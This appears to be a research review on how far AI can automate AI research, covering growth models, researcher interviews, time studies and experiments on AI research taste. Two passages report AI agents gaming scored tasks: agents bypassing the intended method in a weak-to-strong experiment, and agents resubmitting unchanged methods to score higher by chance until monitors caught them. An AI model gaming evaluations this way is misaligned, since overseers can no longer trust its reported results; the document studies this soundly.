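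Efficiency matters even more if AI comes to do all the research, because the capability condition no longer applies once no human-only share remains. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the returns to research in three areas of AI. If returns stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, its pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation.

All these estimates reason from the past in the same way, which Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes as the conventional approach. If algorithms have improved faster than research effort has grown, then AI that does the research should be able to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. But the historical ratio of these two growth rates may be too optimistic for AI, because past growth in effort came mostly from hiring people, and a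 million copies of the same model might duplicate one another's work more than newly hired researchers did.

### Does direction-setting lie on the time-horizon scale?

The estimated fall of 69% a year assumes that METR's test tasks are representative of AI research. Only 15 of the 96 tasks that Tadepalli uses took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5 hours. The value of 1.31 for k depends on those 15 tasks. METR built longer tasks, but it has only estimated how long most of them would take a person. AI systems can already complete research tasks that take experts hours to days, so the human-only share now depends largely on tasks longer than any that have been timed. The mix of lengths also reflects which tasks METR chose to build, and a laboratory's research hours could be spread quite differently.

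Tadepalli found similar or higher values of k in two other datasets, but neither is a sample of AI research. One consists of software issues that developers had been asked to keep under two hours, and the other covers 44 occupations across the American economy.

A deeper problem is that the tasks are well specified, with a clear scope, automatic scoring and little need for outside context. METR rates each task on 16 features that make real work messy, such as unclear goals. The average task has 3.2 of them, and none has more than eight. Direction-setting consists mostly of what these tasks leave out, including deciding what the task should be.

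Length may also be the wrong measure of difficulty for this kind of work. A senior researcher might take ten minutes to decide between two experiments, or a few seconds to notice that a graph looks too good to be true. By Tadepalli's rule, AI took over both tasks when its horizon passed ten minutes, but the horizon doesn't measure how well AI makes such decisions. The rule doesn't hold strictly for technical work either. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days, although AI completes other tasks of that length.

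If part of direction-setting lies off the scale, early measurements could easily miss it. Suppose the human-only share starts at 50%, and 5 percentage points of it never shrink while the other 45 shrink by 69% a year. The share falls to 19%, 9.4%, 6.4% and 5.4% over four years. Its first-year decline is 62%, which anyone measuring it could mistake for Tadepalli's 69%. But for progress to keep accelerating, the share must fall by 58% a year at σ = 0 and by 29% at σ = 0.61, and its decline drops below those rates in the second and fourth years respectively. Progress could not keep accelerating forever, but it could still speed up a great deal, since a share of 5% allows a twentyfold speedup at σ = 0 and a speedup of about 2,000 times at σ = 0.61.

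A task falls within the time horizon when a model succeeds at it half the time, so someone or something still has to check for failures. Tadepalli notes that horizons at 80% success have grown at the same rate as those at 50%, so the choice of threshold does not affect the estimated trend. But as the last section showed, checking limits the speedup even when the human-only share is zero. Checking time must therefore also keep shrinking for progress to keep accelerating, and the calibration does not estimate whether it is.

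Two other simplifications in Tadepalli's model could bias its results in opposite directions. The model counts AI that chooses research directions better than the best people only as a gain in efficiency on that one task, which helps little once other tasks limit progress. But superhuman research taste could make every experiment more useful, so the model may understate how much progress could accelerate. The model also ignores a shortage of chips for experiments, which could prevent an explosion even if both of Tadepalli's conditions held. Whitfill and Wu's two opposite results show how uncertain that limit is.

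### Picking the easy improvements first

In Tadepalli's model, people and AI systems contribute to the same research output, and a shortage of human work reduces the value of AI work. Cunningham and Shetty, two METR researchers, start from a different picture. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), possible improvements to an algorithm are like apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, while AI agents are cheaper but reach only the low ones. If AI can reach a share p of the apples, then:

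**apples remaining = p × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − p) × e^(−r_H x_H)**

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on human and AI effort, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which people and agents find apples per dollar. Unlimited spending on AI makes the first term vanish but doesn't affect the second. If AI can reach 60% of the apples, it can remove at most 60% of what people have left on the tree. After that, people still pick the same fraction of the remaining apples per dollar as before AI arrived.

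A new AI model brings a jump in progress, but growth then returns to its old rate until the next model can make discoveries that this one can't. Running the same agent twice gives much less than twice the benefit, because the first run has already made most of the discoveries within its reach. If agents make discoveries ten times as fast per dollar as people do, but can reach only 60% of them, a laboratory starting in an unexplored field should spend only on agents until they have made about 93% of the discoveries within their reach, and then switch to people.

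Cunningham and Shetty cite as evidence a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Over 77 records, entrants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. AI helped with four recent records. The AI contributions that Cunningham and Shetty describe each saved around 1%, by replacing slow code with a faster library call or by merging two operations. Muon, a new training method that people developed, saved 21%. Karpathy's overnight experiments had similar results. His agent tried about 700 changes over two days and kept about 20, which together gave an improvement of about 11%. These examples date from early 2026 or before, and later models may achieve much larger gains.

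In Cunningham and Shetty's model, improvements are apples and an AI's capability is how high it can reach. Progress can keep accelerating if each generation's reach increases with the number of apples people and AI have already picked. This progress sustains itself if there are enough apples just above the current reach. In terms of time horizons, each doubling of the horizon has to produce enough improvements to more than double the horizon of the next generation.

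This resembles Tadepalli's capability condition, because both depend on how fast AI's reach extends. But in this model people are never a bottleneck for AI, since agents can make the easy improvements without waiting for anyone. Progress fades because those improvements run out. The model also treats AI labour as plentiful, so it has no counterpart to the efficiency condition, which Tadepalli finds harder to meet.

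### Measuring the loop without a list of tasks

It may be possible to measure the strength of the feedback loop without knowing which tasks AI can do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, multiplies three responses together, and acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort grows
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable
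- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

Cunningham and his co-authors put the response of algorithmic efficiency to research effort at about 1, because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate that AI gains about 6.5 points when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The product then exceeds 1 if each extra point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research more than about 15% more productive.

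Recent gains seem to have been smaller. Claude's score rose by 16 points after February 2025, and Anthropic's staff now put their productivity at about four times what it would be without AI. If AI gave no benefit at the start, productivity rose by about 9% per point. Meeting the condition over the whole period would have required about a tenfold rise. The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true value is probably even further below the threshold. But an average over 16 points would not show a recent increase, and the authors expect each point to be worth more now than at the start. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), describe the calibration as very loose and do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

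In this model, tasks that AI cannot do affect how strongly research effort responds to AI capability. If AI helps with only some parts of research, say because it lacks taste, this response weakens as human labour becomes scarce. A feedback loop that is strong enough to keep progress accelerating today can therefore become too weak later, which the authors call a growth spurt. Algorithms can also hit Amdahl's limit when no person is doing any of the work. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computation to zero, the total would only halve.

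The acceleration could also be confined to narrow abilities. AI might get rapidly better at optimizing code and training methods, where it can test its ideas easily, and improve more slowly at work without clear measures of success. The acceleration could sustain itself as long as AI research needs only those narrow abilities. If it also needs research taste, and AI's taste does not improve along with them, the acceleration would be temporary.

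### Research in more than one sector

Tadepalli fixes the number of chips and looks only at software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that help one another. Better software can speed up research on chips, for example, and better chips can speed up research on software. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

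In a simple simulation fitted to recent trends in AI, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors, even though only humans can do the rest. Software research has no human-only share in this simulation, so the result doesn't show whether a small one would hold back growth.

Davidson and colleagues treat that case separately and find that acceleration can survive bottlenecks if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. This agrees with Tadepalli's view that the rate of automation matters more than its level at any one time, although their result also allows hardware to improve. Chan and colleagues cite this result as indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion, but add that researchers lack data on which tasks will stay hard to automate and how much those tasks would slow progress.

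## Interviews and time studies of where research work goes

Nobody has a complete record of how AI researchers divide their time, so the earliest attempts to estimate the human-only share of their work relied on asking them. Studies of other sciences have since added estimates in hours and months.

### What AI researchers expected in 2024

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI, for an hour each. Three worked, or had recently worked, at large AI companies, and the others came from open-source projects, universities and a start-up. Owen sorted the work they described into stages and summarized how hard each task seemed to automate:

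| Stage | Task | Expected difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Creating hypotheses | High-level planning, such as choosing a research direction | Harder |
| Creating hypotheses | Detailed planning of experiments | Unclear |
| Designing experiments | Writing a first working version | Easier |
| Designing experiments | Making existing code more efficient | Unclear |
| Designing experiments | Debugging | Easier |
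| Running experiments | Organizing training across many machines | Unclear |
| Running experiments | Monitoring training runs | Easier |
| Analyzing results | Working out what the results mean | Harder |

High-level planning means setting direction, and analyzing results is a large part of judging them. Both seemed hard to automate because they require deep reasoning about new situations. Six of the eight interviewees called planning extremely important, but by their descriptions it took little time of its own, far less than engineering and debugging.

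Owen also asked how much work would disappear if an AI agent could carry out a well-defined experiment alone, such as replacing one component of a language model with a more efficient version and measuring the effect. Five interviewees thought this would speed up AI research significantly. One of them estimated that it would save 60% of their working time, which by Amdahl's formula would make them at most 2.5 times as fast. Another interviewee expected to save only "hours or days in a multi-month project". The sceptics mostly thought real research programming was more open-ended than Owen's example.

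AI has already exceeded most of the forecasts. Six of Owen's eight interviewees expected that, in the five years to 2029, AI would mainly assist people rather than take over any significant task. One considered a productivity gain of 20 to 50% optimistic. Less than two years later, Anthropic's research staff estimated their own gain at about fourfold. The interviewees were more accurate about which tasks AI would take over first. All eight expected coding and debugging to come before creating hypotheses or analyzing results.

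### A company with no human researchers

For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine a more extreme case. In it, 30 AI copies replaced each person at their company. Each copy had the same skills as the original and thought 30 times as fast, so the company had 900 times as much mental labour. The supply of chips for experiments kept growing at its usual rate.

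The human-only share in this scenario is zero, yet nobody expected research to go anywhere near 900 times as fast:

| Researcher | Speedup of one past project | Usual progress, and how long it would take |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 3 years in 2; 30 years in 10 |
| 2 | 2–10× | 5 years in 1.5 |
| 3 | 8–11×, possibly much more | 60 years in 3 |
| 4 | 10× | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 to 4 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 to 2 |

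Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main limit. If thinking took no time, research would be 2 times faster overall if experiments take up half of today's research time, and 20 times faster if they take up 5%. A laboratory that automated every human task could therefore still see only a small speedup, because its chips would limit how fast experiments run.

The interviewees disagreed about how much research would gain from better direction-setting. Two thought better-designed experiments would speed up the experimental part of a project by only 10 to 15%, while two others thought they would make it at least twice as fast, and perhaps four or five times as fast. One researcher argued that people are already good at choosing experiments and that noise in the data limits how much they could improve. Another thought a few experiments produce most of the value, in which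 case choosing better could help a great deal.

These are guesses by five people whom Forethought found through its own contacts and who probably expect faster AI progress than most of their colleagues do. They made these guesses in March 2024, when AI could not match experts on research programming tasks that took a day. AI now completes some research tasks that take experts days, but no company has yet replaced all its researchers, so the range of 2 to 20 remains untested.

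### More hypotheses than scientists can test

In other sciences, AI already speeds up part of researchers' work. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) describes them as US and UK researchers. They reported saving nearly 7 hours a week on average and putting most of that time back into research. Someone who works 40 hours a week could then do the same work in about 33, an overall speedup of about 1.2.

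About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. A growing backlog of untested hypotheses was reported by 41%, so a shortage of ideas is not what holds their research back. Choosing a research direction may still matter more than before, because a laboratory that can test only a few of its hypotheses has more of them to choose from.

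Checking AI's output uses up some of the time AI saves. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If AI took over all of a scientist's work and checking still took a quarter of the time saved, research could go at most four times as fast if the saving is counted before checking, or five times if it is counted after. The time needed for checking varies widely between fields. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but someone has to make a protein and test it in a living system to confirm its predicted function.

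Usage data also suggest that checking is hardest to avoid where it takes the most skill. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the request required more scientific expertise.

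Codreanu and colleagues recruited the 637 scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and asked them to estimate how much time they saved. The average scientist may therefore save less than 7 hours.

### Physical delay and human judgement in biomedicine

Waiting for cells to grow and deciding what to test next can both delay a project, but only the decision belongs to the human-only share of the work. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) provide data on both in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* They divide a biomedical project into nine tasks and class only one, carrying out the experiments, as physical.

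To estimate how much AI could speed up these tasks, they collected 20 reported speedups from 16 publications. Most were either below 3 times or far higher. They treated a twofold speedup as realistic for current AI and used the higher group to set maximum speedups of 100 times for cognitive work and 25 times for physical work. These maximums come from favourable cases. In one, an AI system writes an encyclopedia-style article in 8 minutes, while human editors report taking 10 to 40 hours. Many of the physical gains come from robots that process samples in parallel and run continuously, rather than from faster individual steps.

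Hebenstreit and colleagues use a calculation similar to Amdahl's formula, in which biological waiting is the part that does not speed up. Their example is a 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of laboratory work, 3 of which are biological waiting. At the maximum speedups of 100-fold for cognitive work and 25-fold for the other laboratory work, the project takes 24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months, a tenfold speedup. Waiting grows from 8% of the project to 83%, and it would limit the speedup to 12-fold even if all other work took no time. None of this limit comes from people, because the calculation also speeds up choosing hypotheses and interpreting results a hundredfold.

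Eight senior biomedical researchers, all of whom had led or coordinated a project published in a high-impact journal, doubted that a hundredfold speedup was possible. Seven thought the figure was too high for generating hypotheses, and all seven who answered the question about experiment design thought it was too high for that task. The researchers found it more plausible for ethics approval and manuscript preparation.

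They also rated 12 factors that might limit the speedup. Three called biological and physical time limits crucial, while two called them minor or insignificant, probably because their projects differed. One project had needed blood samples from 200 people, and another had to wait three months to see the effect of an intervention. Five of the eight rated the need for human strategic direction as a minor or insignificant limit. This is surprising given their doubts about hypothesis generation, but they may have thought that people can set goals quickly even if finding a good hypothesis takes longer. The only limit that all eight rated as at least moderate was how fast the scientific community can absorb, verify and build on new findings, which also involves judging results, but across a whole field.

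### Working out a ceiling from eight projects

The same eight researchers estimated how many months their projects had spent on each task. Added together, the projects took 579 months:

| Task | Months | Share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge synthesis | 23 | 4% |
| Idea and hypothesis generation | 30 | 5% |
| Experiment design | 37 | 6% |
| Ethics approval and permits | 18 | 3% |
| Experiment execution | 159 | 27% |
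| Data analysis | 99 | 17% |
| Results interpretation | 47 | 8% |
| Manuscript preparation | 57 | 10% |
| Publication process | 109 | 19% |

Suppose people still generate hypotheses and interpret results at their current pace, while everything else becomes instant. The human-only share is then 77 of 579 months, or 13.3%, so the maximum speedup is 579/77, or 7.5 times. For the individual projects, the maximum ranges from 5.7 to 16 times.

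Physical delay lowers the ceiling further. If a quarter of experiment execution is biological waiting, as in the 36-month example, the results are:

| What keeps its present length | Months | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis generation | 30 | 19 |
| Biological waiting | 40 | 15 |
| Hypothesis generation and results interpretation | 77 | 7.5 |
| Both of these and biological waiting | 117 | 5.0 |
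| Both of these and all experiment execution | 236 | 2.5 |

If AI could not speed up laboratory work at all, that work would limit the speedup of these projects more than human judgement would. AI research does not have to wait for cells to grow, so the figure of 7.5 is more relevant there, although AI experiments also take time to run.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) combines records of 207,000 research sessions with a survey and a model of research output. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), current AI could take over 27% to 52% of scientists' hours on a new study if they made full use of it, with a median of 38%. At the median, 62% of the time would remain, so Amdahl's formula limits the speedup to about 1.6 times.

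According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), the same study estimates that automating every non-physical step would multiply output by up to 15 or 16 in statistics and computer science. The economists present this as a scenario rather than a forecast. Like the tenfold speedup in biomedicine, it assumes that no judgement is left to people, so it does not show how large the human-only share will be.

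### Time spent and time needed

All these figures measure how long people spend on a task today, but the ceiling depends on the least human time the task needs. A two-hour meeting about results might include ten minutes of decisions that only people can make, with the rest spent on explanations that AI could have prepared. If the time for hypothesis generation and interpretation in the eight biomedical projects shrank in the same proportion, it would fall from 77 months to 6.4, and the ceiling would rise from 7.5 to 90. It is unclear from the survey which ceiling is closer to the truth.

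The gap is especially wide when a study counts calendar time. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite one estimate that peer review takes 17 weeks and another that a reviewer spends only about six hours on each round. Most of the 17 weeks is waiting, which journals could shorten without anyone reading faster. Waiting for people can also slow AI research. If an experiment finishes at midnight and a researcher needs ten minutes to decide what to run next, the next experiment may not start until morning.

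Other errors make the human-only share look too small. One of Owen's interviewees argued that by writing the code for a new kind of experiment, researchers learn which decisions went into it and where to look when a result seems wrong. A time study would count those hours as programming, which AI can do. If an agent writes the code, the researcher may have to spend some of the saved time studying it before judging the result.

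The hours a task takes are also a poor guide to its importance. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated researchers spend 27.6% of their time on data analysis, but that the scientists it surveyed rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. One of the biomedical researchers described a project that had spent 12 months of laboratory work trying to optimize the wrong thing. The decision that led to this may have taken an afternoon, and Amdahl's formula would count only that time. That is correct as long as people keep making such decisions equally well. If AI takes them over, it could speed up or slow down progress by far more than the afternoon saved.

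Owen suggested recording researchers' screens to measure their time properly, and AI companies have since begun to collect their own data, including Anthropic's inventory of its research tasks. Better records would remove the errors that come from relying on memory, but they would still only show how researchers work now. To find out how little human time research needs, someone would have to remove people from particular decisions and see whether the results got worse.

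## Controlled tests of whether AI can choose directions and judge results

Since 2025, several experiments have given AI systems decisions that researchers normally make and compared the outcomes with what people chose or achieved. AI does much better when people have already set the goal and a way to measure success.

### Optimizing code for a fixed goal

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast, Anthropic reports. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

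The figure of 52 depends on how much the starting code can be improved, so it does not mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times faster. Comparing it with the figures for earlier models and people is more informative, because they all work on the same task. But the task hardly requires choosing a direction, and a timer and a set of checks mostly determine how good a result is.

Code that people have already optimized heavily is a harder test. METR (2026) proposes comparing people and agents by an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI. To illustrate this, METR estimates that each further 1% improvement in the language-model training contest that Cunningham and Shetty cite costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Agents are more cost-effective only while they find improvements for less than that.

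### Choosing the next step in an investigation

Researchers set direction on a small scale whenever they decide what to try next in a project. To test this skill, Anthropic examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Anthropic gave several Claude models only the work up to that moment and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which was also given how the session turned out, judged whether the proposal was better than the researcher's choice. It rated the proposal better 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

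These percentages are higher than a fair comparison would give, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had room to improve. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge then preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time.

Nobody has reported how common the two kinds of moment are in ordinary research. If a model won 64% of the time at the weak moments and 20% at the strong ones, about 68% of moments would have to be weak for it to win half the time overall. That seems like a lot of detours for experienced researchers, although many moments probably fall between the two kinds.

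The judge is another weakness, because it is a Claude model and may favor suggestions that resemble its own reasoning. The 20% result rules out a judge that always favors Claude, but not one with a milder bias. The judge was also told where the researcher's choice had led, while nobody carried out the model's proposal to see whether it would have gone better. With only 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points. The test therefore gives some evidence that models are improving at this kind of decision, but little evidence about whether they are better at it than researchers.

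### An open problem with a score

In a larger experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 design and run a series of experiments on an open problem in AI safety. The problem was how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. People may face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents' score was the share of the performance gap they recovered, where 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher and 1 meant it did as well as it would after training on correct answers.

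Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents shared findings on a forum and reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The comparison was uneven because the agents spent far more hours and could invent new methods, while the two researchers only tuned existing ones. Still, the agents chose every experiment themselves, and some agents succeeded in directions the researchers had expected to fail.

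People chose the problem, built the datasets and defined the score. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings. Without these directions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas, and their score fell from more than four times that of the two people to almost three times, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Writing nine vague suggestions takes very little time, so a little human direction made a large difference in this case.

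The agents developed their methods on data about which chatbot responses people prefer, and the methods did not always work on other tasks. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but another scored 0.75 on mathematics and made performance on coding worse. Wen and colleagues tried only one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was 0.5 points, which could easily be noise, and they suspect that they adapted the method badly.

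Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments might compensate for a lack of research taste, which would move the bottleneck from proposing ideas to evaluating them. The experiment supports this for problems with a good automatic score, but even on these the agents tried to bypass the task. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher. Another was supposed to predict whether pieces of code worked, but ran them instead. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, so people were still doing some of the judging.

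A follow-up tested more directly whether agents need people to set their direction. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and flattering users. They collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each idea could take up to eight hours to develop. The agents started from one of these ideas in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. Both sets of runs reached similar scores.

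Removing human direction did not make the results worse, but both groups of agents read the same survey of earlier research, and those given a human idea could abandon it after a fair try. The result applies to choosing a method once people have decided what to fix and how to measure it. Those decisions mattered, because agents that optimized for only one benchmark found methods that did not generalize.

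After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best methods also beat the best human idea for all seven behaviours that the human ideas covered. The comparison favoured the agents, however, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, and each of the agents' results was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

Chen and colleagues had more success near production scale than the earlier project. In about 60 hours, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 tried over 50 ways of training an early version of Opus 4.8. The best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full safety training. These scores came from the same kind of behavioural audit that the agent was optimizing for, so its method may do less well on problems the audit doesn't cover.

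### Independent tests of research taste

All the tests so far come from Anthropic or METR, and most of them compare AI with only a few people. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) makes a more careful comparison, using 24 experts with recent experience at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its eight unpublished AI research problems include choosing training data and making models resist malicious prompts. To separate research taste from programming skill, Jaffe and Sherburn had each person or model only describe experiments and interpret the results, while the same AI programmer wrote and ran the code for everyone.

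Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing a model and the best expert on each problem needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

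The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models are therefore getting much faster at reaching results an expert could reach, but the quality of their best results is improving more slowly.

These problems all had a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. For four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn also ran a version in which they hid the score from the model and didn't tell it how they would calculate it. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, or from about as efficient as the experts to about half as efficient. With four problems, the drop could be due to chance. The experts had also always been able to see their scores, so they might have done worse without them too.

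Jaffe and Sherburn also used an AI model with web access to classify how original the solutions were. Among 540 solutions by AI models, it found none with a major component that was new to the literature. It found none among the experts' solutions either, so problems of this size may not require inventing anything. The test also does not cover choosing which problem to work on.

A researcher with good taste should be able to predict which experiments will work. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models could predict the effects of 288 proposed changes to solutions from eight past data-science competitions. AI models had proposed the changes, half to improve the score and half to worsen it. Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would go up or down 82% of the time, but its predictions accounted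 for only about half the variation in how much the score changed, and every model underestimated the large effects.

Under a simple statistical model, running only the idea that Opus 5.5 ranked highest would achieve about 70% of the best idea's gain on average. This could save a lot of computing when experiments are expensive, but Bansal and colleagues conclude that predictions cannot yet replace running the experiments. They didn't ask people to make the same predictions, so the test doesn't show whether experts would do better.

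*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gives agents more freedom by also letting them choose the question. Six models each received seven recent papers about language models and related topics. Working alone or as a team of copies, each model proposed five small follow-up experiments per paper and ranked them. Separate agents then tried to run all 415 experiments so Kanke could check whether the models had ranked the best ones highest.

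AI auditors judged 194 of the experiments to be sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a way that AI reviewers considered non-obvious. The agents' top choice was the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the first experiment the agent wrote down. This suggests that the models are better at producing worthwhile experiments than at choosing among them. It is hard to tell how large that weakness is without human judges or a group of researchers doing the same task.

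*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely AI agents' research proposals matched papers that people published in 2026. The agents read papers published through the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. Their ideas matched those in the human papers only 18% as closely as the human papers' ideas matched one another. The agents often picked the same problems as people but rarely the same concrete approaches.

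Matching other researchers' ideas is a doubtful measure of taste, because a brilliant idea might match none of them. Zhong and colleagues therefore had experts compare the AI proposals with human papers without knowing which were which. The experts rated the AI proposals lower, especially on how likely they were to succeed, and gave the worst ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. The comparison favours people, because researchers had already tested the ideas in the published papers, while the AI agents could not run experiments. Some of the models were also small and cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

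The difference in feedback may explain why AI looks so much weaker in *IdeaTaste* than in TasteVal. Models in TasteVal could try an idea, see the score and try something else, so a poor first choice wasted only some computing time. In *IdeaTaste* they had to get the approach right without testing it. If so, the weakness matters most in research where each experiment takes weeks or the result is hard to interpret.

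### Judging results

In TasteVal, models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. The same experiment can give slightly different scores each time because training a model involves randomness. The strongest human participants measured this variation in their first experiment and ignored any later improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. Someone relying on its findings might therefore have to repeat some of the experiments, which would take time and chips.

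Agents can also exploit this randomness. In the project by Chen and colleagues, monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem.

Claude now reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic tested this review on older changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. These bugs are a difficult sample, since the engineers who wrote the code had missed them. But Anthropic doesn't report how often the review raises false alarms, which people would have to spend time investigating, so the result doesn't show how much work the review saves.

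A bug is also easier to verify than a research finding. AI judges have a poor record on research ideas. Zhong and colleagues cite studies from 2026 in which AI judges disagreed with experts about which ideas were new, were worse than experts at comparing ideas, and rated unsound ideas as sound. These results are a reason for caution about tests such as Kanke's and Anthropic's next-step test, where AI models decided which proposals were better.

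### When prompting and checking use up the gain

Prompting an AI system and checking its output can take more time than the AI saves. The best-known evidence is a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025, described in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in large, established software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

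Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Developers using AI spent less time writing code but more time writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes by hand, 60 of them writing code, and AI cuts the writing to 25 minutes. If prompting, waiting and checking add 54 minutes, the whole task takes 119 minutes, even though the writing goes more than twice as fast. These developers knew their projects very well, so they had less to gain from AI than a newcomer would.

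The models in that trial are now far out of date, but checking can still be a bottleneck with newer tools. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied records of coding, meetings and other work at 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. Both coding assistants and the more independent AI agents made programmers more productive, but software output rose by less than their productivity did. When firms used agents, code reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision. The study was not randomized, but it covers far more people than METR's trial and includes the work that AI creates for colleagues.

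METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who returned from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, while the 47 new developers took 4% less. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both include zero.

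The true gains were probably larger, because the developers who expected most from AI avoided working without it. Between 30% and 50% said they had left some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he or she avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Other developers refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. METR considers the results very weak evidence about the size of the speedup, though it thinks AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than a year before.

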